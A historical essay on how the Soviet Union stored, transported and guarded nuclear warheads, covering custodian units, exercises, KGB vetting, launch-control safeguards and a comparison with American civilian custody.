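Once they had a valid order, the custodians sent out an assembly brigade, a convoy with a trained crew, temperature-controlled vehicles for the warheads, cranes, radio vehicles and guards. Taking a warhead out of a bunker involved a lot of paperwork. General Nikolai Beloborodov writes in *The War was Averted* that when his depot prepared the warheads for Cuba in 1962, engineers from a testing laboratory monitored every operation and the staff recorded the results in protocols and logbooks. Each warhead travelled in its own metal container. Some were long boxes with a flat base for towing on skids, some were ribbed cylinders that a crew could roll, and others were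 short, upright cylinders.

The people who would fire the missile had no part in this. At an army's mobile technical base, the rules allowed only four of the army's senior officers into the warhead store: the commander, the political chief, the chief of staff and the head of the rocket and artillery service. The missile brigade's commander was not among them. A log recorded every visitor and the length of each visit.

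Warheads travelled long distances by rail, in special carriages called V-60s. Beloborodov's depot was using them in 1962, and 26 of the 32 special carriages at Makarov-1 were V-60s. Beloborodov also describes warheads moving by road at night between a railway station near Murmansk and the dock, in groups of eight to ten vehicles, with escorts at the head and tail and traffic posts along the route. Nobody could overtake, and the drivers had studied the road beforehand. The first train, which brought the loading crews and their equipment, waited in a part of the Northern Fleet's base that the KGB controlled. This slightly supports Penkovsky's claim that the KGB protected warheads in transit, but Beloborodov writes only that the KGB controlled the ground, and he describes the custodians as in charge of the warheads throughout.

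The army's convoys went much further, on marches of up to 500 kilometres, and had accidents. In July 1984, for example, a conscript fell asleep at the wheel of an assembly brigade's command vehicle and crashed it.

The custodians took the warheads by convoy to a meeting point they had agreed in advance with the missile unit, usually in open country, and the missile unit brought the missiles. In the 1981 exercise, custodian crews mated the warheads to the missiles and did the final preparation themselves. Twenty years earlier, the army may have planned to do this farther to the rear. A Soviet general wrote in a classified military journal in 1962 that the front's technical base would assemble the missiles, mate them with their warheads and send them forward to the armies. The missile troops would not have had to meet the custodians, but armed missiles would have spent longer on the road.

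Custody changed hands after the warhead was mated to its delivery system. UNIDIR, describing Russia in 2017, says that another organisation takes over a nuclear weapon only when it is on a delivery system that goes on combat duty. Authority over the custodians could shift sooner, however. In the 1981 exercise, the army's mobile technical base came under the operational command of the army's commander, so one general commanded both the people who held the warheads and the people who would fire them. He still had to wait for a signal from above to issue the warheads, but the peacetime separation had weakened before any warhead was on a missile.

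### Aircraft, air defence and the exceptions

A modern gravity bomb needs no assembly in the field. The custodians take it from the bunker to the aircraft and load it. According to UNIDIR, air-launched cruise missiles take longer because the warhead is in the bunker and the missile is at the air base, sometimes several kilometres away, and the custodians have to join the two before delivering the missile to the bomber. This describes present-day Russia, but the principle was probably the same in the later Soviet decades.

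Sources differ on who moved the warheads. Podvig writes that personnel of the 12th Main Directorate would have taken the weapons out of storage and loaded them on aircraft. Sutyagin, a former Soviet air-defence officer, likewise writes in *Atomic Accounting* (2012) that the directorate's people controlled a warhead from its manufacture until its loading. But the bunkers at Soviet airfields mostly belonged to the air force's own technical bases, and according to UNIDIR, the final transfer of such units to the 12th Main Directorate took place in 2009. Podvig and Sutyagin therefore seem to have simplified, and the specialist who brought out the bomb at a Soviet bomber base was probably an airman from the technical base.

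At an airfield, the aircrews and the bomb specialists served in different units, and the specialists needed an order from the General Staff before they could issue anything. A bomber regiment's commander therefore could not have got a bomb by asking for it. But both groups belonged to the air force, which could promote, punish or transfer them, so a senior air force general would have had more ways to put pressure on the custodians than a general from another service.

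According to Sutyagin, the crews of Soviet and Russian delivery systems never touch the warheads and very rarely see them, and even strategic bombers fly with training dummies. Podvig believes Soviet bombers took off with live nuclear weapons only for nuclear tests. He knows of one landing with a live weapon, after the crew abandoned a test, and thinks it may be the only one.

Anti-aircraft units might have had only minutes to respond to a raid, too little time to wait for a convoy, so the military kept their nuclear warheads with them or close by. Sutyagin writes that a separately controlled technical sub-unit held these warheads and could issue them to the firing sub-unit only on a direct order from the General Staff. Custody was therefore still separate, though the two sub-units were perhaps only a few hundred metres apart. Ships at sea and missiles in silos were a bigger exception, because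 the crews themselves had custody of the warheads.

### What went wrong in exercises

Saichuk describes several cases in which the custodians and the troops they served failed to work together. In one, Bulgarian troops practised for many years with simulated loads, collecting them from a Soviet assembly brigade and flying them to the launch positions in Mi-4 helicopters. Because of secrecy, the Bulgarians did not know the weight or dimensions of a real warhead. They learned almost by accident that the Mi-4 could not carry one, and switched to the larger Mi-8. Saichuk writes that in a war the mistake would have wrecked the front's first nuclear strike, and the commanders would have had to ask Moscow to cover their targets with strategic missiles.

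Saichuk cites no document for the Bulgarian story and gives no date. If it is true, the cause was secrecy, not split custody. The Soviet side could have kept every warhead under its own guard and still told the Bulgarians how much each one weighed.

The exercise of February 1979 is a better test of the split because it required two organisations to find each other. The 14th Guards Army, the main striking force of the Odessa district, was practising the transfer of warheads to its missile brigade. Planners had chosen an inconspicuous meeting point in advance for secrecy. The missile brigade's representatives and the assembly brigade's convoy got lost and could not find each other for a long time. The custodians, whom other soldiers called the "mute" troops, had too few radios to resolve the problem. Neither side heard the radio signal to begin the transfer in time, and the handover failed.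 Until then the army and the district had been earning good marks.

From then on the district's planners chose meeting places that anyone could identify, such as crossroads, which presumably also made the meetings easier for an enemy to spot. The mobile technical base had fifteen radio sets, too few to run its own network and control the six convoys it had to send out. The review also recommended newer vehicles and earth-moving equipment. After an exercise in 1972 the defence minister had ordered units to dig shelters in advance at their reserve assembly areas, but for seven years the base had been unable to comply because it lacked digging equipment.

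Two years later the district held a larger exercise, "Uranium-6". The head of the 12th Main Directorate led it alongside a staff exercise that the district held from 10 to 17 June 1981. The custodians delivered warheads by rail, road and air, handed them to the technical bases and combat units, and practised mating. Saichuk's account relies on the district's report to the Chief of the General Staff, so it deserves more trust than the anecdotes. The report concluded that the nuclear support service as a whole could do its job.

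The report also listed shortages. The front's first strike now had more targets, and the mobile base had to send out up to eleven convoys instead of six. It had only four of the radio vehicles the convoys needed, so at least seven convoys would have gone without one. There were too few storage vehicles to take the cargo of trains arriving from the interior. The custodians also lacked camouflage nets and planned to take them from other troops. The report recommended creating two more mobile bases per district, each with 36 storage vehicles, three or four radio vehicles and a security company. These bases would exist only on paper until the forces went to "Increased" readiness, when they would mobilise.

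Shortages like these were common across the Soviet army. But a combat regiment short of lorries might borrow some from its neighbours, while the custodians needed special vehicles and had few neighbours who knew what they did. Secrecy also made it easier to hide problems. In February 1982, a storage vehicle's warhead compartment burned out at the mobile base of a tank army in western Ukraine. Officers had been keeping petrol cans in it, and vapour from the cans caught fire during a demonstration. The unit concealed the loss and tried to have the vehicle repaired unofficially. The tank army's command found out in 1986.

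### Control against speed

To get a warhead onto a missile, a plotter would have needed an order that passed the check, a trained crew, the right vehicles and a cooperative missile unit. In 1979 two units with a genuine order failed to meet, even though both wanted to. Conspirators would have had the same trouble, and they would also have had to hide their movements from everyone else.

Distance and paperwork delay a lawful release as much as an unlawful one. A code lock on the weapon delays a lawful release less, because it stops only people who lack the code. With good locks, a state can keep warheads close to the launchers and still control their use. The Soviet Union did not have such locks in the early decades, so it had to rely on custodians and on keeping the warheads away from the launchers.

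How much the delay mattered depended on how a war would start. Podvig argues that Soviet planners expected nuclear use to follow a long crisis or a period of conventional fighting, leaving enough time to raise the forces' readiness. A 1977 General Staff Academy lesson, which the CIA circulated in translation in *USSR General Staff Academy Lessons* (1981), is consistent with this. It covers the control of missile troops during the first nuclear strike "in the course of an offensive operation". In such a war, the custodians could have moved warheads forward during the conventional fighting, and a day's delay would have done little harm.

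Under the system in force from 1962, Polnar writes, warheads from the Soviet Union would have taken 18 to 22 hours at best to reach Czechoslovak troops. In October 1961 the Soviet Communist Party had adopted the view that the West was preparing a sudden nuclear attack, and military planners increasingly assumed the same. In such an attack, the Czechoslovak front would have had to start fighting without nuclear weapons of its own and depend on Soviet strategic strikes. The new requirement was delivery within three hours.

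Delays also endangered the warheads, because central depots and regional bases could not move. If an assembly brigade left late, as happened during the irregular alert in Belarus in 1976, an enemy strike could have destroyed the warheads in their bunkers before the army could use them. The mobile bases partly addressed this, since their vehicles served as the field depot once they had dispersed. But a warhead on a lorry in a wood was protected only by the guards travelling with it, without a bunker or a 17-kilometre fence. The warheads would therefore have been easiest to seize during a crisis, when a state has most reason to worry about officers acting on their own.

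One compromise was to move warheads only part of the way to the combat units. According to UNIDIR, in what Russian planners call a "threatening period", the custodians would take warheads from a central depot to a storage site at or near an operational base and keep custody of them there until further orders. This would complete the longest part of the journey in advance without handing the warheads to the combat units, and it may also serve as a signal to an adversary. Russia reportedly practised such a move in February 2013. In a genuine crisis, warheads could instead go directly from a central depot to the combat units for immediate mating.

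In Czechoslovakia the planners first tried to speed up transport. The army set up three mobile technical bases in 1963 and, a year later, helicopter units to carry warheads. According to Polnar, the Soviet generals were still not satisfied. In December 1965 the two governments agreed to build three depots on Czechoslovak soil, with Soviet soldiers in charge of the warheads.

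## How were the custodians chosen and watched?

The KGB approved the people who worked with Soviet warheads, and it looked mainly for disloyalty, foreign connections and loose talk. Once they started work, their commander, a political officer and a KGB special department each reported on them to a different superior. The military relied on training to make them competent and on ordinary discipline to keep them sober, with mixed results. Historians know much more about the general clearance rules than about how the KGB applied them at a warhead depot.

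### Who served

According to Saichuk, about 1,290 people worked at Makarov-1, the central depot west of Kyiv. A little over half were conscripts, a third were civilians, about 8 per cent were officers, and about 5 per cent were warrant officers, career soldiers ranking between sergeants and officers.

Officers did most of the work on the warheads themselves. The CIA (1962) obtained and translated a 1961 article from the Rocket Forces' classified bulletin about training the staff of a new technical base. The engineers and technicians in the base's assembly teams are officers. Conscripts presumably did most of the driving, guarding and railway work, and the driver in the 1984 command-vehicle crash was a conscript. Conscripts served for two years (three before 1967), so a depot the size of Makarov-1 had to take in about 350 new ones a year, and clear them all if they all needed clearance.

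Officers stayed much longer. Podvig told Scripps News, in *This Russian Force Stands Between Putin And A Nuclear Strike*, that the directorate's people spent their whole careers at one site and changed only their job titles. A depot therefore had a small permanent staff who had known one another for years, and a much larger group of young men passing through.

The directorate reportedly had 30,000 servicemen in 1998, 45 per cent of them officers, but the source of these figures is too uncertain to rely on. At Makarov-1, officers were about 12 per cent of the people in uniform. Both percentages could be right, because the directorate also ran test ranges, research institutes and training centres, which probably had a larger share of officers, and because the Russian army was short of conscripts in 1998. Russia now also advertises for contract soldiers. The Russian Ministry of Defence's leaflet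 *Служба по контракту в 12 Главном управлении Министерства обороны Российской Федерации* (2026) ("Contract Service in the 12th Main Directorate") lists "absolute reliability", physical endurance and technical competence as requirements.

Few custodians seem to have published memoirs. General Beloborodov did, but his is about taking warheads to Cuba. The two officers Saichuk quotes at length were army men who visited warhead stores but did not work in them. Accounts by conscripts are even harder to find, so the rest of this section describes the system mostly as its managers and inspectors saw it.

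### Clearance

A Soviet citizen needed a clearance, or *dopusk*, to work with anything secret. Lezina (2020), in *Soviet state security and the regime of secrecy*, reconstructs the rules from KGB and government orders. A clearance on form No. 1 gave access to work and documents "of special importance", form No. 2 to top secret ones, and form No. 3 to secret ones. For the two higher forms, each institution drew up a list of the posts that required them. The KGB had to approve the list and then each person, so it influenced which jobs counted as sensitive and who got them.

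Lezina writes mostly about factories and institutes. In the armed forces, the KGB's Third Chief Directorate, its military counterintelligence branch, ran the checks through the special departments. Saichuk and Verkhovtsev, the former head of the 12th Main Directorate, do not say which form a warhead technician needed. Form No. 1 seems likely for anyone who worked on the warheads, and much less likely for a conscript with a job like sweeping the railway platform.

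Lezina writes that the checks rested on a loyalty principle, which helped the authorities filter out people they considered politically undesirable. The sources are less clear about how much a custodian's relatives, nationality or party membership counted. Verkhovtsev writes only that security offices had checked the people who serviced warheads, and that these people had high professional, moral and psychological qualities. Neither he nor Saichuk names any facts that would disqualify a candidate.

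Custodians' relatives very probably mattered, because the rules treated any foreign contact as a danger. Present-day Russian practice supports this inference. Russian Life (2025), drawing on an investigation by the Russian group Dossier, reports that the officers who look after the president's nuclear briefcase must declare relatives living abroad, even in allied Belarus. They also need approval for their holiday destinations and routes, and military counterintelligence supervises the renewal of their clearances. But these officers serve post-Soviet Russia and are not warhead custodians.

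Party membership can't have been a general condition of service near nuclear weapons. A second article on party work in missile units from the 1961 bulletin, also translated by the CIA (1962), describes one missile battery as a model because of its active party organisation. That battery had eight party members, while a single section of a technical battery could have more than twenty specialists. Most of the younger men probably belonged to the Komsomol, the party's youth league, which had its own organisers in the batteries. Assembly teams had a higher share of officers, so they may have had more party members.

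The government's secrecy instruction of 1948 listed nine obligations and ten prohibitions for people with access to secrets, and the 1987 edition had eighteen of each. From 1948 onwards, they were forbidden any contact with foreigners outside official duties. A decree of June 1947 had already set severe penalties for disclosing a secret by accident or through negligence. The official list of state secrets grew from 12 sections in 1926 to 146 in 1980, and from 1959 the list was itself secret. Lezina, who gives all these figures, does not discuss warhead depots, but even dairies had secrecy departments, and the depots' rules can hardly have been looser than theirs.

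Bill Moon, the American official who later worked with the custodians, told Scripps News that in Soviet times they could not even have their picture taken. Podvig said in the same report that people called them "deaf and dumb" because they were supposed to tell nobody anything and hear nothing.

### The closed town

Most of the permanent staff at a central depot lived beside it, in a town that outsiders could not enter freely. Makarov-1's town had 27 apartment blocks, a school with 536 places, a kindergarten with 280, shops, a bank, a cultural centre, and a military hospital with maternity and children's departments. A family could raise a child there from birth to seventeen or eighteen and seldom need anything from outside.

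The town had 966 flats and the depot had about 590 officers, warrant officers and civilian workers, so there were probably enough flats for all of them, as well as for teachers, shop staff and perhaps pensioners. Many Soviet families waited years for a flat. A custodian who lost the job, or the clearance it depended on, presumably also lost the flat, the school and most of the neighbours. No source describes the authorities using this as a threat, but custodians would have understood the risk without being told.

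Closed towns also made surveillance easier. The KGB and interior ministry staff in Makarov-1's town had 3,200 residents to watch, few enough for a diligent officer to know most of them by sight. Trips out of town probably involved the KGB too. Bukharin describes consultation with the KGB over holidays in the atomic industry's cities, but a depot commander is unlikely to have had more freedom than a plant director.

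The arrangement depended on the state providing for the custodians. The American analyst Bruce Blair told a US commission on missile threats that by the late 1990s shortages of housing and food had demoralised the custodians, along with the missile and submarine forces, and that desertions and suicides had risen (Blair, *The Plight of the Russian Military and Nuclear Control*). Verkhovtsev, who had every reason to present those years favourably, admits that many officers left in search of a better life, but says the core of the engineering staff stayed.

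### Three lines of reporting

A custodian's commander, political officer and special department reported to different organizations. The commander of a central depot reported to the 12th Main Directorate, and the commander of an army's technical base reported to the army. The political officer was formally the commander's deputy but reported through political organs to the party's Central Committee. The special department reported to the KGB's Third Chief Directorate. A commander who wanted to hide a problem therefore had to keep it from both the political officer and the special department, or persuade them to keep quiet.

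The article on party work describes the political officer's job. It appeared in a secret publication for generals and officers, so its author could be blunt, although much of the text is exhortation. In a well-run battery, the commander drew up the plan for political education with the secretaries of the party and Komsomol organisations, and the battalion's political officer helped and then approved it. Political officers were to teach soldiers to hate American imperialism, warn them about foreign spies and make sure they kept secrets. They were also meant to understand the missiles and help with training, and the author complains that those who did not know the equipment avoided decisions on important questions.

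The political officer was thus a manager as much as a watcher. If a battery failed an inspection, it reflected on him as well as on the commander, so he had more reason to fix a problem quietly than to report it.

One of his tasks was in tension with split custody. He wanted political officers to educate the assembly brigades, which prepared the warheads, and the launch batteries, which would fire them, "in the spirit of combat cooperation". He praised a brigade under an Engineer Major Novozhilov for coordinating skilfully with its launch battery. This made sense for an army that expected to fight, and the failed meeting of 1979 in the Odessa district shows what happened when the two sides did not work well together. But separation restrains a plotter partly because the people with the warheads do not know the people with the missiles, and the party was helping them get to know each other.

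It is less clear how much ideology the custodians absorbed. Podvig, who knew several former heads of the directorate, described them to Scripps News as "very responsible, very professional people" and not really ideological. Moon had a similar impression. But both were describing senior officers, apparently from meetings after 1991, when generals had little reason to repeat Party ideology.

The special department had powers that the other two lacked. According to a 1989 FAS account, it controlled soldiers' personnel files or at least had immediate access to them. It monitored telephone calls and letters, recruited informers among the troops, and could investigate disclosures of military secrets and losses of secret documents. By 1989 a military tribunal had to try these cases, though the special departments had held trials themselves in Stalin's time.

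*Is the Possibility of a Third World War Real?* (Jones 2019) gives examples of what such a network could report, drawn from the Ukrainian KGB's archive. In February 1962 the Ukrainian KGB told the republic's party leadership that at least three missiles made in Ukraine had proved unready for combat since 1961. Two had supposedly passed their tests, but a KGB source revealed that nobody had tested them properly. The report concerned the condition of the missiles, not espionage or disloyalty, and it reached the party without going through the army. In June the KGB told its own supervisors in Ukraine that secrecy at the missile sites was "completely inadequate".

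Intercepting letters also worked, at least once. In early 1983 the KGB arrested Klavdia Malinovskaya, a typist at the headquarters of an air defence army, after it intercepted two letters from her to the American embassy in Moscow. She had sent typed documents about air defence forces and offered to tell "the right people" more. A typist in that post would have needed a clearance, so the surveillance caught someone the vetting had passed.

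Jones's cases concern missile and air defence units. Similar reports on warhead custodians, if any survive, may be in Kyiv, since 38 of the nuclear support sites were in Soviet Ukraine. But the special departments answered to Moscow, and their files may have gone there.

### Getting into a warhead store

A clearance alone did not let anyone see the warheads. At an army's mobile technical base, even the four senior officers on the access list needed the agreement of the head of the special department to bring anyone along, and every visit was logged. Soviet offices handled secret papers similarly. A separate section, usually called the First Department, held them, and cleared employees could get them only from its staff.

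The list kept the number of suspects small if something went wrong, and the log let an investigator work out who had been inside and when. Neither could show what a visitor had done there, so the custodians relied on working in groups for that. Verkhovtsev describes crews of at least three who follow the rule "listen, do, check" and carry out instructions strictly in order, with one person responsible for each operation. He presents this as current practice in 2011 and does not say when it began.

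Both controls depended on people being willing to enforce them. In 1976 an army commander brought unapproved visitors into a store over the special department's objection, and nobody stopped him.

The secrecy that kept out spies also kept out most of the people who might have noticed bad practice. The lists went by rank, and a senior officer with the right to enter did not necessarily know how a warhead should be kept. The artillery chief who found warheads in sealed barrels was allowed into the store, but he had to take the chief engineer's word that containers of water would deal with dry air.

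### What the vetting left to others

A loyalty check does not test whether someone can service a warhead. In 1961 the Rocket Forces were setting up technical bases faster than they could find specialists, and the training article describes how they dealt with this. Some officers came from other branches of the armed forces. Some technicians had no secondary technical education and knew little about electrical or radio engineering. The article suggested teaching them in a separate group, with five hours of lessons and two hours of compulsory private study a day. Forming a base could take a year or more, and for much of that time it had no practice warheads or manuals from the industry.

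The staff improvised. One unit wrote its own safety manual from the published rules of civilian ministries, covering explosives, cranes, batteries and radioactive substances. It also built a model, at less than a seventh of full size, of the electrically heated cover that kept the warhead at the right temperature. The staff were learning the work after they had been chosen, partly from openly published books on instruments and atomic energy that the author recommended. Verkhovtsev dates the directorate's coherent system for selecting and training engineers to the mid-1960s, so this evidence from 1961 probably shows the arrangements at their weakest, and it comes from the Rocket Forces' bases rather than the central depots.

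Drunkenness was a disciplinary matter. The article on party work lists it among the "misdemeanors which disgrace the name of a Soviet soldier", and its author wanted commanders to use peer pressure against it. He also reports that in one unit the soldiers on guard and their commander had walked away from a combat missile, and that men had wandered off from units on combat duty. Another of his examples is a Private Sadchikov, who had given away secret information in a letter to his parents. All these men had presumably passed whatever checks applied to them.

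The record is thinnest on stress and mental health. Verkhovtsev, writing about 2011, describes psychological selection, regular monitoring throughout a career and a quick check of a person's condition before the most critical jobs. All staff who handle warheads take a lie detector test, and there are tests for drugs. He credits foreign cooperation with supplying lie detectors and equipment for detecting drugs and alcohol, which suggests that much of the testing began after 1991. It is not known whether Soviet custodians had anything comparable, though an army doctor or an attentive commander may have done some of this informally.

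Even the newer system did not cover everyone who carried a gun. In October 2019 a conscript, Ramil Shamsutdinov, shot and killed eight fellow servicemen and wounded two more at one of the directorate's units, in the closed town of Gorny.

The petrol fire of February 1982, which ruined a storage vehicle at the 8th Tank Army's mobile technical base, is the best test of the three lines of reporting because an order from the army's headquarters supports the account. The fire happened in front of people attending a demonstration lesson. The officers who hid it hoped to keep the vehicle until the army was due to write it off a few years later.

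The army's command learned of the fire in 1986, and the commander issued an order about it. That November he also ordered punishment for those responsible for the 1984 road accident in the same unit. Perhaps a single inspection uncovered both.

For four years, then, army headquarters learned nothing through the commander's reporting line, and the tank army presumably went on counting a vehicle that could no longer carry a warhead. No foreigner was involved, no secret got out, and everyone who had been in the room had a reason to say nothing. The political officer and the special department may not have known, though with so many witnesses that is hard to believe. They may have known and kept quiet, to protect the unit's record or because a burnt-out lorry wasn't the sort of thing they were looking for. Or the special department may have reported it to the KGB, and nobody there told the army.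 Saichuk's account does not show which of these happened.

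## Why were warheads kept apart, and why did that end for missiles and submarines?

Soviet leaders kept warheads away from launchers mainly so that nobody below them could use one by accident or without orders. At first they also had little choice, because bombs came in parts and early missiles could not stand ready for long. They gave up separate custody on ships at sea and in missile silos because it would have kept them from using those weapons in time. They kept it almost everywhere else until the Soviet Union broke up. Fear of an army coup may also have mattered, but it explains less of the historical record.

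### Possible motives

The simplest explanation is technical. Podvig attributes the tight control of the first decade to the complexity of the weapons. The first intercontinental missiles also could not maintain a high degree of readiness, so there was little point in fitting warheads to them. If these technical limits were the only reason, each type of weapon should have left the depots soon after engineers solved its problems. Bombs and shells that need no assembly should have gone early, and warheads for long-range missiles should have followed once crews could keep the missiles fuelled, leaving little but spares in the depots by the 1970s.

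Leaders may instead have feared accidents and unauthorised launches, whether from a fire at an airfield, a misread order, or a colonel deciding to start a war. Handler quotes General Anatoly Gribkov, who oversaw the deployment to Cuba in 1962, as saying that the military kept warheads and delivery vehicles apart until it had "more sophisticated safeguards against accidental launches". *Newsweek* reported in 1969 that the same worries had led the Soviets to keep warheads as much as 50 miles from their missile sites. If these fears were the reason, warheads would have joined their launchers only once the safeguards existed, starting with fixed, fenced launchers and ending with aircraft, lorries and submarines.

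The third possibility is that the leadership feared its own army. Barron's remark about a "future internal struggle" is the bluntest statement of this fear. It comes from a poor source, but the idea does not depend on him. A general with troops, a grievance and a dozen nuclear bombs would be very hard to remove from command. If that was the main worry, we would expect the leadership to have kept control longest of weapons that a rebel could use at home, such as aircraft bombs and the army's short-range missiles and shells, and to have wanted someone other than soldiers to look after them. It could more safely have given the military control of intercontinental missiles, or of submarines thousands of miles from Moscow.

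### Submarines and silos

The navy was the first exception. In the late 1950s, its crews began to take nuclear torpedoes and early cruise and ballistic missiles aboard. A submarine that sailed without warheads would have had to return to port for them at the start of a war, when the port was a likely target.

The navy's experience suggests that fear of accidents was not the only consideration. Podvig describes accidents involving nuclear weapons on submarines as "rather frequent", because the patrols were continuous and the work was dangerous. Submarine crews were also the hardest to supervise, and the early naval weapons had no blocking devices to stop a captain from using them. Even so, sailors had custody of live weapons some years before the missile crews on land did. The leadership seems to have accepted the risk because otherwise the navy would have had no nuclear weapons in the first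 days of a war.

Missiles on land took longer. The early ones stood on combat duty while their warheads were in storage. If the 1965 American estimate correctly placed the storage sites inside the launch complexes, and *Newsweek* was right about the 50 miles, the distance between missiles and warheads varied a good deal between bases.

In the second half of the 1960s the Rocket Forces began to deploy large numbers of missiles in silos, where they could stay ready for long periods. The troops lowered each missile into its silo and fueled it. Warhead specialists, who may have belonged to the Rocket Forces at the time, fitted the warhead only after fueling and then transferred custody of the armed missile to its crew.

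This sequence meant that the riskiest handling was over before the warhead arrived. The navy's 1977 explosion in Kamchatka began when a crew damaged the fuel tanks of a missile that already had its warhead on. The Rocket Forces seem to have learned from their own accidents. According to an official account, no armed missile blew up in its silo after two UR-100s did in 1967. In the 1970s, the Rocket Forces removed the warheads from some old UR-100s before leaving the missiles in place to find out how long they would last.

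Handler thinks mating became routine partly because the missiles improved, particularly the storage of liquid fuel and the silos themselves. Strategy also favored keeping warheads on missiles. Competing missile design bureaus argued over how the country should use its missiles, in a dispute that became known as the "small civil war". A government commission appointed to settle it recommended absorbing an American attack and then retaliating. Under that plan, a warhead in a depot was nearly useless, because the attack would probably have destroyed the depot, the road and the convoy before anyone needed them, so the best place for a warhead that had to survive was a hardened silo. But Podvig also says that nobody gave questions of strategy much attention for most of the 1960s, so the first silos may have received their warheads simply because the new missiles made it possible.

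The 43rd Rocket Army, based mainly in Ukraine and Belarus, had about 200 warheads in 1962 and 1,875 in 1985, according to Saichuk. Part of the growth came from missiles with several warheads each, such as the SS-19 with six and the SS-18 with ten. At Handler's estimate of 240 to 400 warheads per central depot, storing all 1,875 away from the missiles would have filled five to eight depots. Most were probably on missiles at any one time, though Saichuk does not give the number.

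The silos were in effect now storing the warheads, which made the change hard to undo. In the late 1990s American and Russian officials discussed taking several thousand warheads off missiles under arms control agreements. Handler found that Russia as a whole probably had enough storage space, but that depots near some missile and submarine bases might not have been able to take them quickly enough. By then, some people were arguing that warheads should not be separated from missiles because there was nowhere to put them.

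### What stayed in the depots

By the end of the Soviet period, warheads were routinely kept on intercontinental and submarine-launched missiles, on tactical naval weapons at sea, and apparently on the interceptors of the strategic missile defence system. The rest were stored apart from their launchers. In September 1991 Marshal Mikhalkin, who commanded the ground forces' missile and artillery troops, told the newspaper *Izvestia* that this was true of his warheads. Handler gives both Russian and American estimates of the shorter-range arsenal in 1991.

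| Weapons for | Russian estimate | American estimate | Warheads in peacetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Army missiles | 4,000 | 2,800 | Apart |
| Army artillery | 2,000 | 2,000 | Apart |
| Anti-aircraft missiles | 3,000 | 2,800 | Apart, often close by |
| Tactical air force | 7,000 | 4,000 | Apart |
| Naval aircraft | 2,000 | 1,200 | Presumably apart |
| Ships and submarines | 3,000 | 2,200 | Aboard when at sea |

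The two estimates differ by thousands, but in both, about 85 per cent of these weapons belonged to forces other than ships and submarines. Probably few of them still needed assembly by then. A nuclear shell needed little further preparation after it left the factory, but the army still had to request it.

Long-range bombers surprised Western observers most, because the Americans had flown armed ones. General Anatoly Solovyev, deputy commander of the long-range air force, told *Literaturnaya Gazeta* that Soviet bombers had never carried real nuclear weapons on patrols or exercises. Some aircraft stood on ready alert, he said, but ground crews would have had to attach the missiles before take-off. According to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Bombers Carried 'Dummies'*, *Literaturnaya Gazeta* gave the danger of accidents as a main reason, and a Western embassy official added that a pilot "might decide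 to fly somewhere else". An air-power specialist at Sandhurst, the British military academy, refused to believe Solovyev, because unarmed bombers on the ground would be easy to destroy. Podvig's later work supports Solovyev's account.

The Soviet Union could leave its bombers unarmed partly because it relied on them less than the United States did. In 1987 it had 165 bombers with 860 warheads, while the United States had 361 bombers with 5,070. Soviet planners could rely on missiles to retaliate and load the bombers only if a crisis gave them time.

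Anti-aircraft missiles are a better test of motive, because their crews might have had only minutes to fire. If military need alone had decided who held the warheads, they would have been kept on the launchers. Instead, the separate technical sub-units held them until the General Staff ordered their release. That made sense only if someone in Moscow worried more about a battery firing a nuclear missile on its own authority than about it firing too late. There were many such batteries, and fairly junior officers commanded them.

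### Locks instead of distance

Once a crew had custody of an armed missile, storing warheads separately could no longer prevent an unauthorized launch by that crew. Podvig writes that the launch order to the first silos went through the ordinary military communication system, and blocking devices came late. Gribkov's account, in which the safeguards came before the warheads, therefore looks doubtful for these missiles. For perhaps several years, the main barriers were discipline and the code check on orders.

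The engineers who designed the later command system studied how many people should take part in a launch decision. They aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That target was probably impossible to test, but it shows how ambitious they were. Blair thought that Soviet safety features often exceeded American standards.

The most important safeguard was the preliminary command. Normally in peacetime, the missiles and their control equipment physically could not carry out even a genuine launch order, and the General Staff could not change this by itself. If the General Staff received a credible alarm, its duty officer would have set up a conference call, probably with the General Secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they agreed, they would have sent the preliminary command from their terminals.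 Some of these were portable, and *Adventures of the "Nuclear Briefcase"* (Tsypkin 2004) describes what happened to them during the coup attempt of August 1991.

The preliminary command connected the links of the command system so that a launch order could pass through them. The General Staff would then have waited for confirmation of the attack, which Podvig thinks would normally have meant nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If the leaders still wanted to retaliate, the launch order would have carried a code proving it was authentic, a code for the type of strike and the release codes for the weapons. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* gives more weight than Podvig's later paper to early-warning signals and less to waiting for explosions, but in both accounts no launch order could go out until the leadership had sent the preliminary command.

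Missile crews ended up with custody of the warheads but very little power over their use. They could not launch without codes from above, and a backup system called Perimeter gave the state a way to launch missiles without the crews. It could send up special rockets that would broadcast the launch order and codes over the missile fields for 20 to 50 minutes, and missiles in silos could respond automatically.

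These controls had weaknesses that physical separation did not. Leaders might have sent the preliminary command fairly early in a crisis, because it was not itself a launch order, and the codes would then have been the main remaining barrier. The controls also depended on a few people in Moscow. A plotter who wanted bombs from scattered depots would have had to deceive or overpower the custodians at each one, while a plotter who controlled the General Staff's command centre and the leaders' terminals would have been in a position to launch the whole missile force.

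### The American handover

In the United States, civilians kept custody of nuclear weapons for longer than the Soviet atomic industry did. The Department of Defense's declassified *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) sets out the arguments for and against civilian custody. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the weapons to the Atomic Energy Commission and allowed the president to transfer them. Some supporters of the Act wanted to prevent abuse by the "brass hats", and others thought the armed forces were too authoritarian to respond well enough to the public.

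In 1948 Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, also made the technical argument for civilian custody. He insisted that the weapons were too complicated for soldiers to maintain and that scientists needed to inspect them in order to improve them. The military replied that the people who would use a weapon in battle needed experience handling and repairing it, and that dividing control between "two masters" risked confusion. President Truman sided with the civilians that summer, citing public policy, the close connection between custody and research, the efficiency of the existing arrangements and the state of the world.

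The civilians then gradually lost custody. In 1950, around the outbreak of the Korean War, Truman let the military store bombs without their nuclear components in Britain, on Guam and aboard an aircraft carrier. The Commission kept the nuclear components in the United States, ready to be flown out. In 1951 Truman gave the air force a small number of complete weapons for Guam. President Eisenhower released more in 1953, but in 1955 he ruled that weapons with a yield above 600 kilotons should stay in civilian custody even at military bases.

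In practice civilian custody became rather artificial, and one of the commissioners called it "an empty concept" as early as 1951. Civilian custodians had to accompany the nuclear parts on ships and depended largely on military networks for communications. In 1956 the Commission and the military solved the problem at sea by letting a military officer act as custodian on the Commission's behalf. By 1957 commanders at bomber bases were doing so too, so the same officer could be the Commission's custodian of a bomb and also fly it for the air force.

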